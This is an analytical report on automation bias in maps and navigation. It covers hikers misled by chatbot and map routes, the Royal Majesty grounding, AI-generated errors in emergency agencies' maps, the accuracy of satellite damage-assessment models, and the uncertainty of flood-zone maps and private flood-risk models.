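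These accounts point to different errors. The chatbot's output was wrong if the route went up the cliff, whereas he made a navigation error if he lost a usable route and kept walking. Determining which happened would require the planned route and a record of where he walked. He had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, so even a faulty plan may not have come from the chatbot alone.

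The directions followed by hikers rescued in July 2026 are better documented, because the hikers had printed them. *In Google Maps We Trust… NOT* (Masiar, 2026), a post for the volunteer rescue team at Lions Bay near Vancouver, describes these directions, which covered part of the Howe Sound Crest Trail. Google Maps had estimated 2 hours 55 minutes to a peak called West Lion and 2 hours 18 minutes from there to Lions Bay, a total of 5 hours 13 minutes. The route is nearly 18 kilometres long, climbs well over 1,300 metres and includes scrambling, and Masiar calls the estimate wildly optimistic. The printed sheet listed left turns and slight lefts, like directions across a town, and did not warn of the terrain. A guidebook or a local hiker could have warned them. Masiar told The Narwhal, a Canadian news magazine, that she recommends AllTrails for maps, one of the tools the teenager on Crown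 Mountain had used.

The year before, the same team had helped two hikers who ran into spring snow on Unnecessary Mountain in flat-soled sneakers. Landymore writes in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* that they "heedlessly followed" advice from ChatGPT and Google Maps, but he doesn't say what ChatGPT told them about snow or shoes, or whether they asked. When the team's leader tried ChatGPT himself, the quality of its answers depended heavily on the question. A novice who doesn't know there may be snow in spring is unlikely to ask about it.

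### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Official accident investigators can establish far more than a reporter who talks to a rescue team. One of the best-documented cases is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage from instrument records, testimony and tests of the equipment. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives the following sequence:

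1. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the cable of its GPS antenna began to separate, and by 1:12 p.m. the satellite signal had gone for good.
2. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating the position from the last known one, the ship's speed and its heading. This method ignores wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest.
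3. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR". It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm.
4. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the false position, and the map on the console showed the ship on its planned track.
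5. At about 6:45 p.m. on 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.
6. From about 8:30 p.m., lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer, now in charge of the watch, did nothing.
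7. He did not see the next buoy either. When the master asked about it, he said that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
8. Shortly after 10:10 p.m., a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer again took no action, and at 10:25 p.m. the ship hit a shoal about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were.

Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

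The officers had two ways to check the GPS receiver, but neither was independent of it. The autopilot sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from its own estimate. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed while the ship drifted. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the receiver. A planner makes the same mistake by checking a vegetation map against a soil map when both are based on the same climate data.

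The chart room had an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which calculates positions from radio stations on land. It showed the right position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, it would have been about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

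The officers' trust in the GPS during the first day was understandable, though not careful. The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, and earlier signal problems had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so the officers had learned to take silence to mean that all was well. The NTSB compares this with a 1987 airliner crash in Michigan, in which the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps' position. In both cases, people used a backup alarm as their main check and made an omission error when it stayed silent.

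By the evening of 10 June, the officers had direct evidence that the map was wrong and could easily have checked it. The NTSB describes them as "sailing the map display". The second officer had one radar on, set to a range of six miles. At twelve miles, it would have shown Nantucket. He could also have walked to the chart room and read the Loran-C.

The officers also made too little use of instruments that were accurate. They had left the depth sounder's alarm at zero, its harbour setting, instead of three metres, which might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The accident was therefore not a good reason to distrust electronics in general. The NTSB also cites a study of 100 marine accidents, which found that lack of knowledge about equipment contributed to 35 per cent of them. The most common problem was that crews misused their radar or did not use it.

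The NTSB's statement of the probable cause lists over-reliance first, but also includes the second officer's failure to act, the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment. The receiver's manufacturer expected any connected device to detect when the receiver's data were marked invalid, while the autopilot's manufacturer expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen coordinates. A loose cable could therefore cause a position error throughout the system without setting off its alarm.

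### Missing journeys, selected stories and hindsight

Accident reports don't record how often people use the same tools safely. Peterson reports that the share of Grand Teton National Park visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 per cent in about a year. If hikers on Mount Shasta used AI at the same rate and it had no effect on safety, about three of the dozen or so people or groups rescued there in a typical year would have used it. Rangers know of one rescue in 2026 that involved AI use, although they may not have asked everybody.

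Total rescue counts are not much more informative. Peterson writes that search-and-rescue calls in Wyoming have gone down, from 377 in 2024 and 466 in 2025 to 312 so far in 2026. But the 2026 figure covers less than ten months. At the same rate, the year would end with about 385 calls, between the two earlier totals. On Mount Shasta, where the yearly number is so small, random variation could easily hide a 10 or 20 per cent increase.

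News reports are also a selected sample. Lin and colleagues warn that newspapers may over-report deaths. But if a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to say what the device had recommended, so some fatal cases never enter the collection. About 97 per cent of their articles came from five English-speaking countries. News reports also reveal almost nothing about under-reliance, because if a driver ignores a correct detour and gets stuck in snow, the newspaper will probably report the snow and leave out the ignored detour.

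Collections of incident reports can also present a guess as fact. After a rescue on Mount Fromme in British Columbia in 2023, a search manager told CTV News that he believed people kept getting lost there because Google Maps showed a trail that did not exist. He also said that a hiker had been found dead on the mountain in 2021. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its entry *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023) states as fact that the hiker had followed the non-existent trail and attributes at least one death to the map error. Another entry, *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains* (2026), blames AI advice for the helicopter rescue of two Lithuanian tourists. Without the rescuers' own account, that entry is a reason to investigate the case but not evidence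 of its cause.

Hindsight makes warnings look more obvious than they were. The missed buoy, the red lights and the discoloured water appear within a few lines of each other in the account of the *Royal Majesty*, but the second officer encountered them over about two hours, along with everything else that happened on his watch. Judging people by rules that existed before the accident helps guard against hindsight. The master's standing orders required officers to report a missing buoy, and rangers on Mount Shasta recommended turning back at noon long before these three hikers arrived. The couple in Nevada had no such rule to follow. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many other drivers reached the same road and turned around, which nobody recorded.

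## Emergency agencies: wrong published maps and automated damage maps

A wrong route usually endangers one car or hiking party, but a wrong map from an emergency agency can mislead a whole county because newsrooms and residents share it, assuming the agency has checked it. Three such maps came to light in 2026. The evidence that AI produced them ranges from an agency's confirmation to a secondhand account.

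### Three wrong maps in 2026

The best-documented wrong map is a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, which the National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted on social media. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’*, a Washington Post story from January, that the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and showed that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the larger gusts. Neither town exists, nor do several other places on the map. The Weather Service confirmed that a local office had used AI to make the base map, which is the background of place names that forecasters put the weather on.

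Nothing suggests that the wind forecast itself was wrong. But anyone at the office could have looked up one of the invented towns and found that it didn't exist, so publishing the map was over-reliance. The map also wasn't labeled as experimental. John Sokich, who worked at the Weather Service for 45 years, said that its policy is to label experiments and that he thought the omission was an oversight. The agency published the map on a Saturday and deleted a post containing it on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. It isn't clear whether anyone at the agency had noticed the error before then. Mellen reports no harm, and the forecast winds were fairly mild.

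Officials in DeKalb County, Georgia, sent out a satellite map of recent suspected arsons. The map put roads in the wrong places, and its label for North Indian Creek Drive contained shapes that only resembled letters. Interim fire chief Melvin Carter told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he didn't know exactly where the map came from but thought someone had taken an image from Google. The county's GIS department, which had not been involved, made a new map after the newspaper asked about the errors, but some Atlanta-area newsrooms published the inaccurate one.

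It is reasonable to suspect that AI made the map, but the county has not confirmed it. Two AI researchers told the newspaper that the mistakes were typical of AI-generated content. One of them, Pascal Van Hentenryck, got similar mistakes when he asked Microsoft's Copilot for a map of the fires, which shows only that a chatbot could have produced the county's map. Carter apologised, said the map was only meant to show the general area, and promised that the county would discuss how it reviews material before release. The newspaper reports no injury or loss, but a resident who used the map to judge how close the fires were could easily have misjudged the distance.

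The evidence for the third case is weaker. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a meteorologist in Alabama phoned Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. The meteorologist said a county emergency manager had published an inaccurate graphic made with a chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports the story as Myers told it to a journalist, without naming the manager or the county.

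Myers is well placed to hear of such cases, but her account does not establish exactly what was wrong with the graphic, whether anyone else reviewed it or whether anyone acted on it. She said the manager wanted local people to take the risk seriously and that the AI "did what he wanted it to do". If so, he had little reason to check the graphic for faults.

As far as anyone knows, all three agencies published their maps without an adequate check. None of the accounts describes a person who saw evidence against the map and trusted the computer anyway, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did when he ignored the lights on Nantucket. Failing to check a map and dismissing evidence against it need different remedies. A colleague with a road atlas would have caught the errors in Idaho and DeKalb County within minutes, but only if the office believed the atlas over the computer. Catching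 the sting jet error would have required a meteorologist.

The three cases can't show how common such maps are. Misspelled towns are easy to spot, but if a map has real names and puts a shelter on the wrong side of a river, the error might never be reported in the news. Bittle writes that most emergency management agencies do not permit generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. Staff who use it against the rules have little reason to report the results.

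Errors like these can also cause under-reliance. In December 2025, the Weather Service's parent agency announced a set of AI weather-prediction models, which many experts welcomed. These models have almost nothing in common with an image generator that invents town names. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen that a faulty graphic doesn't make the science behind the forecasts wrong, but residents who remember "Whata Bod" may distrust the forecasts anyway.

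### How satellite images become building labels

Automated damage maps are a harder problem than invented towns, because people may examine them carefully and still be unable to tell which labels are wrong. Rescue coordinators want such maps within hours of an earthquake or storm. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, note that human experts still produce most of them by inspecting the images, which is slow and expensive. The automated version typically works like this:

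1. An analyst obtains an image taken after the disaster and, if possible, an earlier image of the same place, and lines them up.
2. The software lays building outlines, or footprints, over the images. These usually come from an existing map.
3. People mark some buildings as damaged or intact, and a model learns from these examples. The examples may come from earlier disasters, from the new one or from both.
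4. The model compares the two images, or examines only the later one, and estimates whether each pixel belongs to a damaged building.
5. The software works out the damaged share of each footprint. If 180 of a building's 400 pixels look damaged, the share is 45 per cent.
6. A threshold turns the share into a label. With a threshold of 40 per cent, this building counts as damaged. With 50 per cent, it counts as intact.

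Some models score each building directly rather than pixel by pixel. With either method, a map that shows only the final label doesn't show how close a building came to getting a different one.

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform that maps damage using only an image taken after the disaster, because earlier images are often old or missing. Models trained on past disasters lose accuracy on a new one, so an analyst marks examples of damaged and intact buildings on the new image and trains a small model for that scene alone. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. In a faster version, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and the software scores the rest in seconds.

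Each step can introduce errors. Footprints from an old map may omit new houses or sit a few metres away from the buildings in the image. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that this kind of misalignment reduced a damage model's performance by at least 39 per cent on drone images taken after two hurricanes in Florida. If an outline covers several small buildings, the collapse of one may not reach the threshold. Rubble that falls outside a building's outline doesn't count towards its damage. Overhead images also can't show damage hidden under an intact roof, such as a cracked column.

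How much damage a satellite image shows also depends on the type of disaster. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested models on free, medium-resolution satellite images and reports the best results for wildfires, floods and tsunamis, which change large areas at once. The models detected no damage from an earthquake in Mexico. Even after fires, smoke or large trees can hide damaged buildings from satellites, as *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) points out.

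The labels can be misleading. One common scale has four levels, "destroyed", "damaged", "possibly damaged" and "no damage". Cioppa and colleagues object that "possibly damaged" describes the analyst's doubt, not the state of the building. Some researchers suggest counting such buildings as intact. That may be sensible for training a model, but a rescue team reading the map would want to know which buildings the analyst was unsure about.

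### Accuracy on the ground and in the image

The table gives the precision and recall of the labels in maps of several recent disasters. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, and recall is the share of damaged buildings that the map flags. For Turkey, the recall figures come from *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025), and the precision figures are calculated from its results. The figures for the other disasters come from Robinson and colleagues.

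| Map | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork tornado, Mississippi, 2023 | Field survey | 86% | 80% |
| Turkey earthquakes, 2023, Microsoft's map | Ground reports for 13 health facilities, satellite images for 25 | 60% | 43% |
| Turkey earthquakes, 2023, Google's map | The same 38 facilities | 75% | 43% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, 2025, Black River | People's reading of the images | 82% | 96% |
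| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, 2025, Montego Bay | People's reading of the images | 71% | 86% |
| Cyclone Gezani, Madagascar, February 2026 | People's reading of the images | 79% | 97% |

The most recent maps have the highest recall, but this doesn't show that the technology has improved. For Jamaica and Madagascar, analysts checked the labels by looking at images, so damage that can't be seen from above wasn't counted, and missing it wasn't counted as an error. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such figures measure agreement with an expert's reading of the scene.

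The Turkish data show that a damage map's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what it is checked against. Ramachandran and colleagues checked both maps at 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Seven of the 38 facilities had serious damage, and each map found three of them. The researchers judged damage to hospitals by what two people could see in satellite images. By that standard, Microsoft's map found all three damaged hospitals and Google's found two. For dialysis centres, they used reports from the ground, which identified four damaged centres. Microsoft's map found none of these and Google's found one.

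With only seven damaged facilities, the 95 per cent interval for recall runs from 10 to 82 per cent. Dialysis centres are also smaller than hospitals and closer to other buildings, so the type of comparison may not be the only reason for the gap. In a review of 50 facilities, Ramachandran and colleagues found 11 errors in identifying damage, six of them involving buildings that had apparently collapsed completely. Missing these buildings is more worrying for rescue work. The model may not classify flat rubble as a damaged building because it no longer looks like a building.

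People can also disagree about what an image shows. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that people had given to 15,814 buildings after three US hurricanes, once from satellite images and once from drone images. The labels differed for 29 per cent of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20 per cent relative to the drone labels. Drone images are much sharper, so their labels may be more accurate, but confirming this would require inspections on the ground. A model that reproduced the satellite labels perfectly would score 100 per cent for precision and recall against those labels, but would still disagree with the drone labels on 29 per cent of the buildings.

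Ground comparisons are rare because agencies often can't share their inspection records. The largest that Manzini and colleagues could find covered 830 buildings.

After earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, Robinson and colleagues mapped about 72,000 buildings on the coast of La Guaira state, of which clouds hid 3,000, and flagged 8,400 as damaged. DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* (2026) cites a NASA analysis of other satellite images, which estimated that about 59,000 buildings on the same stretch of coast were probably damaged. The areas and definitions are not identical, but the second estimate is still about seven times the first.

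Official inspections don't show which map was more accurate. By late August, inspectors had rated 11,001 of 60,785 homes (18 per cent) as "high risk", but a home can have visible damage without being high risk, and inspectors may have gone to the worst streets first. A planner who had seen only one of the two satellite estimates would have had no reason to suspect that the other was so different.

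### What 875 flags mean

Suppose an earthquake destroys 500 of a town's 10,000 buildings. A damage map detects 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,500. It therefore flags 875 buildings, 400 correctly and 475 wrongly, and misses 100 that were destroyed. Recall is 80 per cent, but precision is only 46 per cent, because the 5 per cent false alarm rate applies to 19 times as many buildings as were destroyed.

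An agency that accepted every flag as correct would announce 875 destroyed buildings, which is 75 per cent too many. If it sent a crew to search each one for half an hour, ten crews would need about 44 hours each and would spend 24 of those hours at buildings that are still standing. If someone driving past could see within two minutes that a flagged building is intact, dismissing all 475 false flags would take about 16 hours of work in total, compared with 238 hours for full searches.

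Searching only the flagged buildings is the more dangerous mistake. Crews who do this never reach the 100 destroyed buildings that the map missed, however carefully they work. If people are trapped in one destroyed building in ten, and the map misses those buildings as often as the rest, the crews miss about ten buildings with survivors. This omission error is easy to make because a long list of flagged addresses keeps everyone busy.

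The 100 missed buildings are among 9,125 unflagged ones, so a crew would have to visit about 91 on average to find one. Other information, such as emergency calls or reports from neighbours, is more useful for finding them. A quick survey of unflagged buildings can at least help estimate how many were missed. If inspectors visit 300 at random and find three destroyed, the best estimate for all 9,125 is 91 destroyed buildings, although the result is compatible with anything from about 20 to 260.

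Precision also changes with the severity of the disaster, even if the model works equally well everywhere:

| Destroyed buildings, of 10,000 | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 538 | 40 | 7% | 10 |
| 500 | 875 | 400 | 46% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 2,750 | 2,400 | 87% | 600 |

In a lightly damaged town, 13 of 14 flags are false, and crews who discover this may stop using the map. In a badly damaged town, nearly every flag is right, so crews have good reason to trust the flags, but the map misses 600 destroyed buildings. Crews who check only flagged buildings would not find the missed ones, so the map would seem most accurate in the town where it misses the most buildings.

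An agency that only needs the total can correct for both kinds of error. It multiplies the number of flagged buildings by the precision and divides by the recall, which in the first example gives 875 × 0.457 / 0.8 = 500. HASTE makes an estimate of this sort from a sample of checked buildings. For Black River in Jamaica, it estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, with a 95 per cent interval from 26,000 to 37,000. The total can be about right even when many individual labels are wrong, so an agency cannot use it to decide whether a particular house needs a rescue team.

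Clouds hid 65,000 of Black River's 110,000 building footprints, and HASTE marked these as unknown. Someone who reads "unknown" as "not flagged", and so as probably safe, would ignore more than half of the buildings.

### How responders have used damage maps

The most serious known harm from misread damage images came from human labelling errors, with no model involved. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of inspections on the ground, and the people labelling the images got some wrong. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the US National Academies, which found that the errors led to the demolition of houses that their owners could have repaired. Having relied too much on the images, the agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future events, and may now forgo overhead images where they would be good enough.

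There is very little direct evidence about the people who use automated maps. Manzini, Perali and Murphy trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use their drone-image model and were surprised by how little interest the practitioners took in accuracy. Only one question was about the model's test results, whereas practitioners cared a great deal about whether its output would work with their existing software. Of the 21 who filled in a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

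The model's accuracy was low enough to justify more questions. On disasters that were not in its training data, the best model scored 0.55 on a measure that combines precision and recall across five damage classes, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.18. But the lack of questions is weak evidence of complacency, because the training had already covered the model's limitations and the usual direction of its errors. And when the researchers used the model after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, they inspected every result by hand before passing it to emergency managers, which was feasible because there were only 415 buildings in total. They say their team can't keep doing this in larger deployments.

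After the Venezuelan earthquakes, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that coordinates volunteer mappers, tried to check damage maps on a larger scale. It combined damage estimates from up to three AI sources and gave more weight to places where they agreed. In four days, 600 volunteers then helped check the predictions on an app called MapSwipe, according to the charity's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*. Several volunteers looked at each area and marked it as damaged or not sure. The charity's *Validated damage areas* counts damage in an area as confirmed if more than half of those volunteers marked the area as damaged.

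This procedure can remove false alarms, but it can't find damage the AI missed, because the volunteers see only the areas the AI flagged. In the example of 10,000 buildings, suppose volunteers reject 380 of the 475 false flags and keep all 400 correct ones. Precision rises from 46 to 81 per cent, but the map still omits 100 destroyed buildings. Rescue teams might then be more willing to skip unflagged streets because the map is labelled "human validated", even though the volunteers never checked those streets.

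The volunteers also worked from overhead images, so their agreement with the AI is not independent evidence about damage that such images can't show. The charity itself notes that several people can be wrong together, advises publishing only with caveats, and says that remote checks need to be combined with field data.

Other organisations in Venezuela also presented their results as provisional. The UN's disaster mapping programme, UN-SPIDER, passed on one suspicious spot in a satellite image as a case to verify, even though a second type of image pointed to the same building. Five days after the earthquakes, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) used satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions to estimate the rubble at 1.2 million tonnes. UNDP's *The power of data* says every report warned that field inspections had to confirm the figure. By September, the government was working with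 a total of 2.1 million tonnes, so a contractor who had taken the first figure as final would have planned for little more than half of the work.

Rescuers seem to have used maps mainly to decide where to go. Pacific Disaster Center's *Case Study—Venezuela M7.2 and M7.5 Twin Earthquakes* describes how the center supplied building damage data to help plan and prioritise searches, but this is the provider's own account. *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage* (Cox, 2026), a post by the GIS company Esri, describes rescuers who carried printed maps into the worst-hit areas. Clouds blocked the satellites at first, and much of the shared map's information came from residents' reports of collapsed buildings. On the ground, the international teams went from building to building with dogs, listening devices and cameras.

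A team that searches a whole street in this way can correct the map's errors on that street, but it can't undo the decision to search that street first. None of these accounts records whether a team passed over a damaged street because a map showed no damage there, or ignored damage that a map had marked correctly. It is therefore unknown how often teams rely too much on automated damage maps in real rescues.

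### Speed and coverage

The strongest reason to use automated maps despite their errors is that better information comes too late. During the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, satellite images became available at 9 a.m. Pacific time, and Microsoft's researchers delivered a map of 1,700 damaged buildings by 1 p.m. Ramachandran and colleagues note that ground assessments of health facilities often take weeks or months, and that official assessments may leave out pharmacies and private clinics. The Venezuelan inspections had covered about 61,000 homes after two months, which is useful for rebuilding but too late for rescuing people trapped under rubble in the first week.

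Human analysts can't easily keep up with the images either. At recent US disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, and decision-makers typically looked at them at least a day after the flights. Manzini, Perali and Murphy expect running a model where the drones land could speed up decisions by a day or more, though they have not yet measured this. Their model took 18 minutes for the 415 buildings, not counting the time to align the images and check the results.

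Even with the flawed map in the example, crews need only 875 visits to find 400 destroyed buildings, whereas crews with no information would have to visit about 8,000 of the 10,000 buildings. In practice, crews always have some information, because they can see smoke, hear calls for help and know which districts have weak buildings. The map should therefore be compared with what crews would have done using those clues alone, but none of the evaluations described here makes that comparison.

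Some decisions also don't require a damage label for every building. Ramachandran and colleagues tested a coarser method that treats a health facility as probably damaged if it stands in one of the worst-hit blocks, each an eighth of a square kilometre. With this method, Microsoft's map identified five of the seven damaged facilities instead of three, and Google's identified four. Precision fell to 56 per cent for Microsoft and 44 per cent for Google, because some facilities in badly damaged areas were still intact. That is too inaccurate for deciding which hospital to evacuate, but it may be good enough for deciding which neighbourhood needs a field clinic.

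## Planning: field evidence on use, misuse and non-use of model maps

Planners usually have weeks to check a map, while rescue coordinators may have only hours. If time pressure were the main cause of over-reliance, planning offices should see less of it. This is hard to test because officials often follow a map for reasons other than trust. A building inspector enforces a flood line because the law requires it, and a patrol officer drives to a marked square because a sergeant gave the order. Officials who act on a wrong map they could have checked are therefore over-relying on it only if they were free to do something else.

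### How a modelled flood becomes a legal line

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) designates land in the United States as high-risk if it has at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, a yearly chance of 1 per cent adds up to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, explain how this probability becomes a line with legal force:

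1. Engineers estimate the height of the ground. For the early maps they used contour lines, which could be wrong by metres.
2. A hydraulic model simulates the flood and gives the height the water would reach.
3. Mapmakers compare the two heights and draw the boundary where the water would meet the land.
4. FEMA publishes the boundary. Inside it, the lowest floor of a new house must be above the modelled flood height, and owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance.

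On flat ground, a small error in height can move the line a long way. If the modelled water level is 30 centimetres too low, the line moves 6 metres on a hillside that rises 5 metres in every 100, and 300 metres on a plain that rises 1 metre per kilometre. Ostriker and Russo cite an estimate that the line is four to five times more uncertain in flat areas such as Florida than in hilly ones. Maps also go out of date. FEMA is supposed to update them every five years, but in 2017 more than half were older than that.

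Even when the line on a flood map is accurate, houses with similar risks on either side of it face very different legal requirements. A house with a 1.1 per cent chance of flooding each year has to meet the rules, while a neighbour at 0.9 per cent does not, although their chances of flooding over 30 years are 28 and 24 per cent.

A planner who applies the rules at that line is not showing automation bias, even if the line is wrong, because the law requires it. Bias becomes a question when planners have discretion, such as whether to put a school 50 metres outside the line. Approving the site would be over-reliance if the planner's own files contained photographs of a flood there and nobody looked at them.

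Landowners can ask FEMA to correct its flood maps, which leaves a record of some errors. But owners inside the mapped flood zone have a financial reason to ask and owners outside it usually don't, so the corrections probably show far more places where the maps overstated the danger than where they understated it.

### Building and insurance near the line

Ostriker and Russo compared land on either side of the first flood zone boundaries drawn in parts of Florida in the 1970s and 1980s. Mapping was so crude then that the real flood risk should be about the same just inside and just outside the zone. Development today is 9 per cent lower just inside. *The effects of flood zone designations on land development* (2024), a thesis on Harris County, Texas, estimates a much larger difference of 64 per cent. The two results may differ because of the place, the measure of development or the age of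 the boundaries. Ostriker and Russo avoided recent boundaries because landowners have had developed plots removed from the flood zone, which makes building inside it look rarer.

Developers can respond this way without believing the map. Ostriker and Russo estimate that raising a house above the flood height adds 25 per cent to construction costs, and that buyers would pay 23 per cent more for an equivalent house outside the regulated area. Either would be a reason to build outside that area.

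In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024), Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues examined whether the floodplain boundary attracts building to the land just outside it. Using land-cover data for 2,330 counties, they found that 24 per cent of all developed land lies outside the floodplain but within 250 metres of it. About 15 per cent of the land in this strip is developed, compared with 6 per cent inside the floodplain and 4 per cent more than two kilometres away.

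Many buildings therefore stand where a modest error in the line would matter, but these figures are weak evidence that the line led people to build there. Towns grew up beside rivers long before FEMA mapped them, and the next strip, from 250 to 500 metres, is almost as built up, at 14 per cent. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land grew by 18 per cent in the nearest strip and by 17 to 20 per cent across all the zones outside the floodplain. If the line had made people feel much safer just beyond it, growth there should have been faster than further away. Growth inside the floodplain was slower, at 13 per cent, which fits the evidence from Florida that the rules discourage some building.

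Insurance coverage differs much more sharply. About half of homeowners inside flood zones have flood insurance, compared with 2 per cent outside, according to figures that Ostriker and Russo cite. Some people outside may think the danger ends at the boundary, as some readers do with the edge of the hurricane cone. Others may know the risk but choose not to buy insurance that isn't required. These groups can't be told apart from coverage rates. The uninsured half inside the zones may include people who ignore a correct warning, as well as people who have no mortgage or can't afford the premium.

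Officials don't always treat the floodplain as a place to avoid either. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Carolina researchers examine new construction in floodplains* describes an analysis of five million land parcels in North Carolina. One of the researchers says that communities FEMA had rewarded for their efforts on flood risk were still allowing more housing in floodplains. This may be lawful, and raised houses are safer, but these communities don't seem to be deferring to hazard maps.

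Rejecting the maps altogether would increase flood damage. Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules based on them reduce expected damage by 60 per cent, about three-quarters of it because new houses are built higher and the rest because some are built elsewhere. They also estimate that the rules achieve at most a tenth of the possible economic benefit, because a single boundary makes them too strict for fairly safe places in the zone and too lenient for the most dangerous ones. The flaw is in how the law uses the model, so better checking by local planners would not remove it.

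### Competing estimates for the same house

Planners and homebuyers can now consult flood-risk estimates besides FEMA's maps. Property websites such as Redfin and Realtor.com show flood scores for individual homes, and CBS News reports that the newer models include climate projections, which FEMA's maps generally leave out. Some differences from FEMA's maps are therefore deliberate, since a forecast for 2050 estimates future risk rather than today's. ASFPM, the US association of floodplain managers, calls such data very useful at national scale but asks whether they can replace FEMA's mapping.

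The private models also give different estimates of present risk. *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares estimates from CoreLogic and First Street for about 83 million single-family homes. Both companies estimate the average annual loss from damage, which the table gives per $10,000 of rebuilding cost. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two companies' estimates rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

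| | Flood | Wildfire | Hurricane wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreLogic's average loss | $5.50 | $0.70 | $3.80 |
| First Street's average loss | $5.80 | $0.90 | $4.40 |
| Average gap between the two for the same home | $9.00 | $1.10 | $3.20 |
| Correlation between homes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between neighbourhoods (census tracts) | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between counties | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

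For flooding, the companies almost agree on the national average loss, but the average gap between their estimates for the same home is larger than that loss. For any home with estimates a and b, the gap equals a + b − 2m, where m is the smaller of the two. Using the averages in the table, 9.00 = 5.50 + 5.80 − 2m, so m averages $1.15. This means only about a fifth of the flood loss that either company predicts is also predicted by the other for the same home. For hurricane wind, the same calculation gives about three-fifths.

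If a city used one of these models to choose the 100 riskiest homes for a flood buyout, the other model might produce a very different list. Using larger areas helps only somewhat, since the two models' county averages have a correlation of just over 0.5 for both flood and wildfire.

Other comparisons also found that models disagree about individual properties. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026), in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, cite a study of Los Angeles in which two flood models agreed on which properties were at risk only about one time in four. They also describe a 2024 comparison of the firms XDI and Jupiter Intelligence, whose results were similar for whole states but showed "systematic differences" for individual properties. CarbonPlan, the research group that made the comparison, also asked seven other firms for data, but they declined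 or did not respond (Insurance Journal, 2024).

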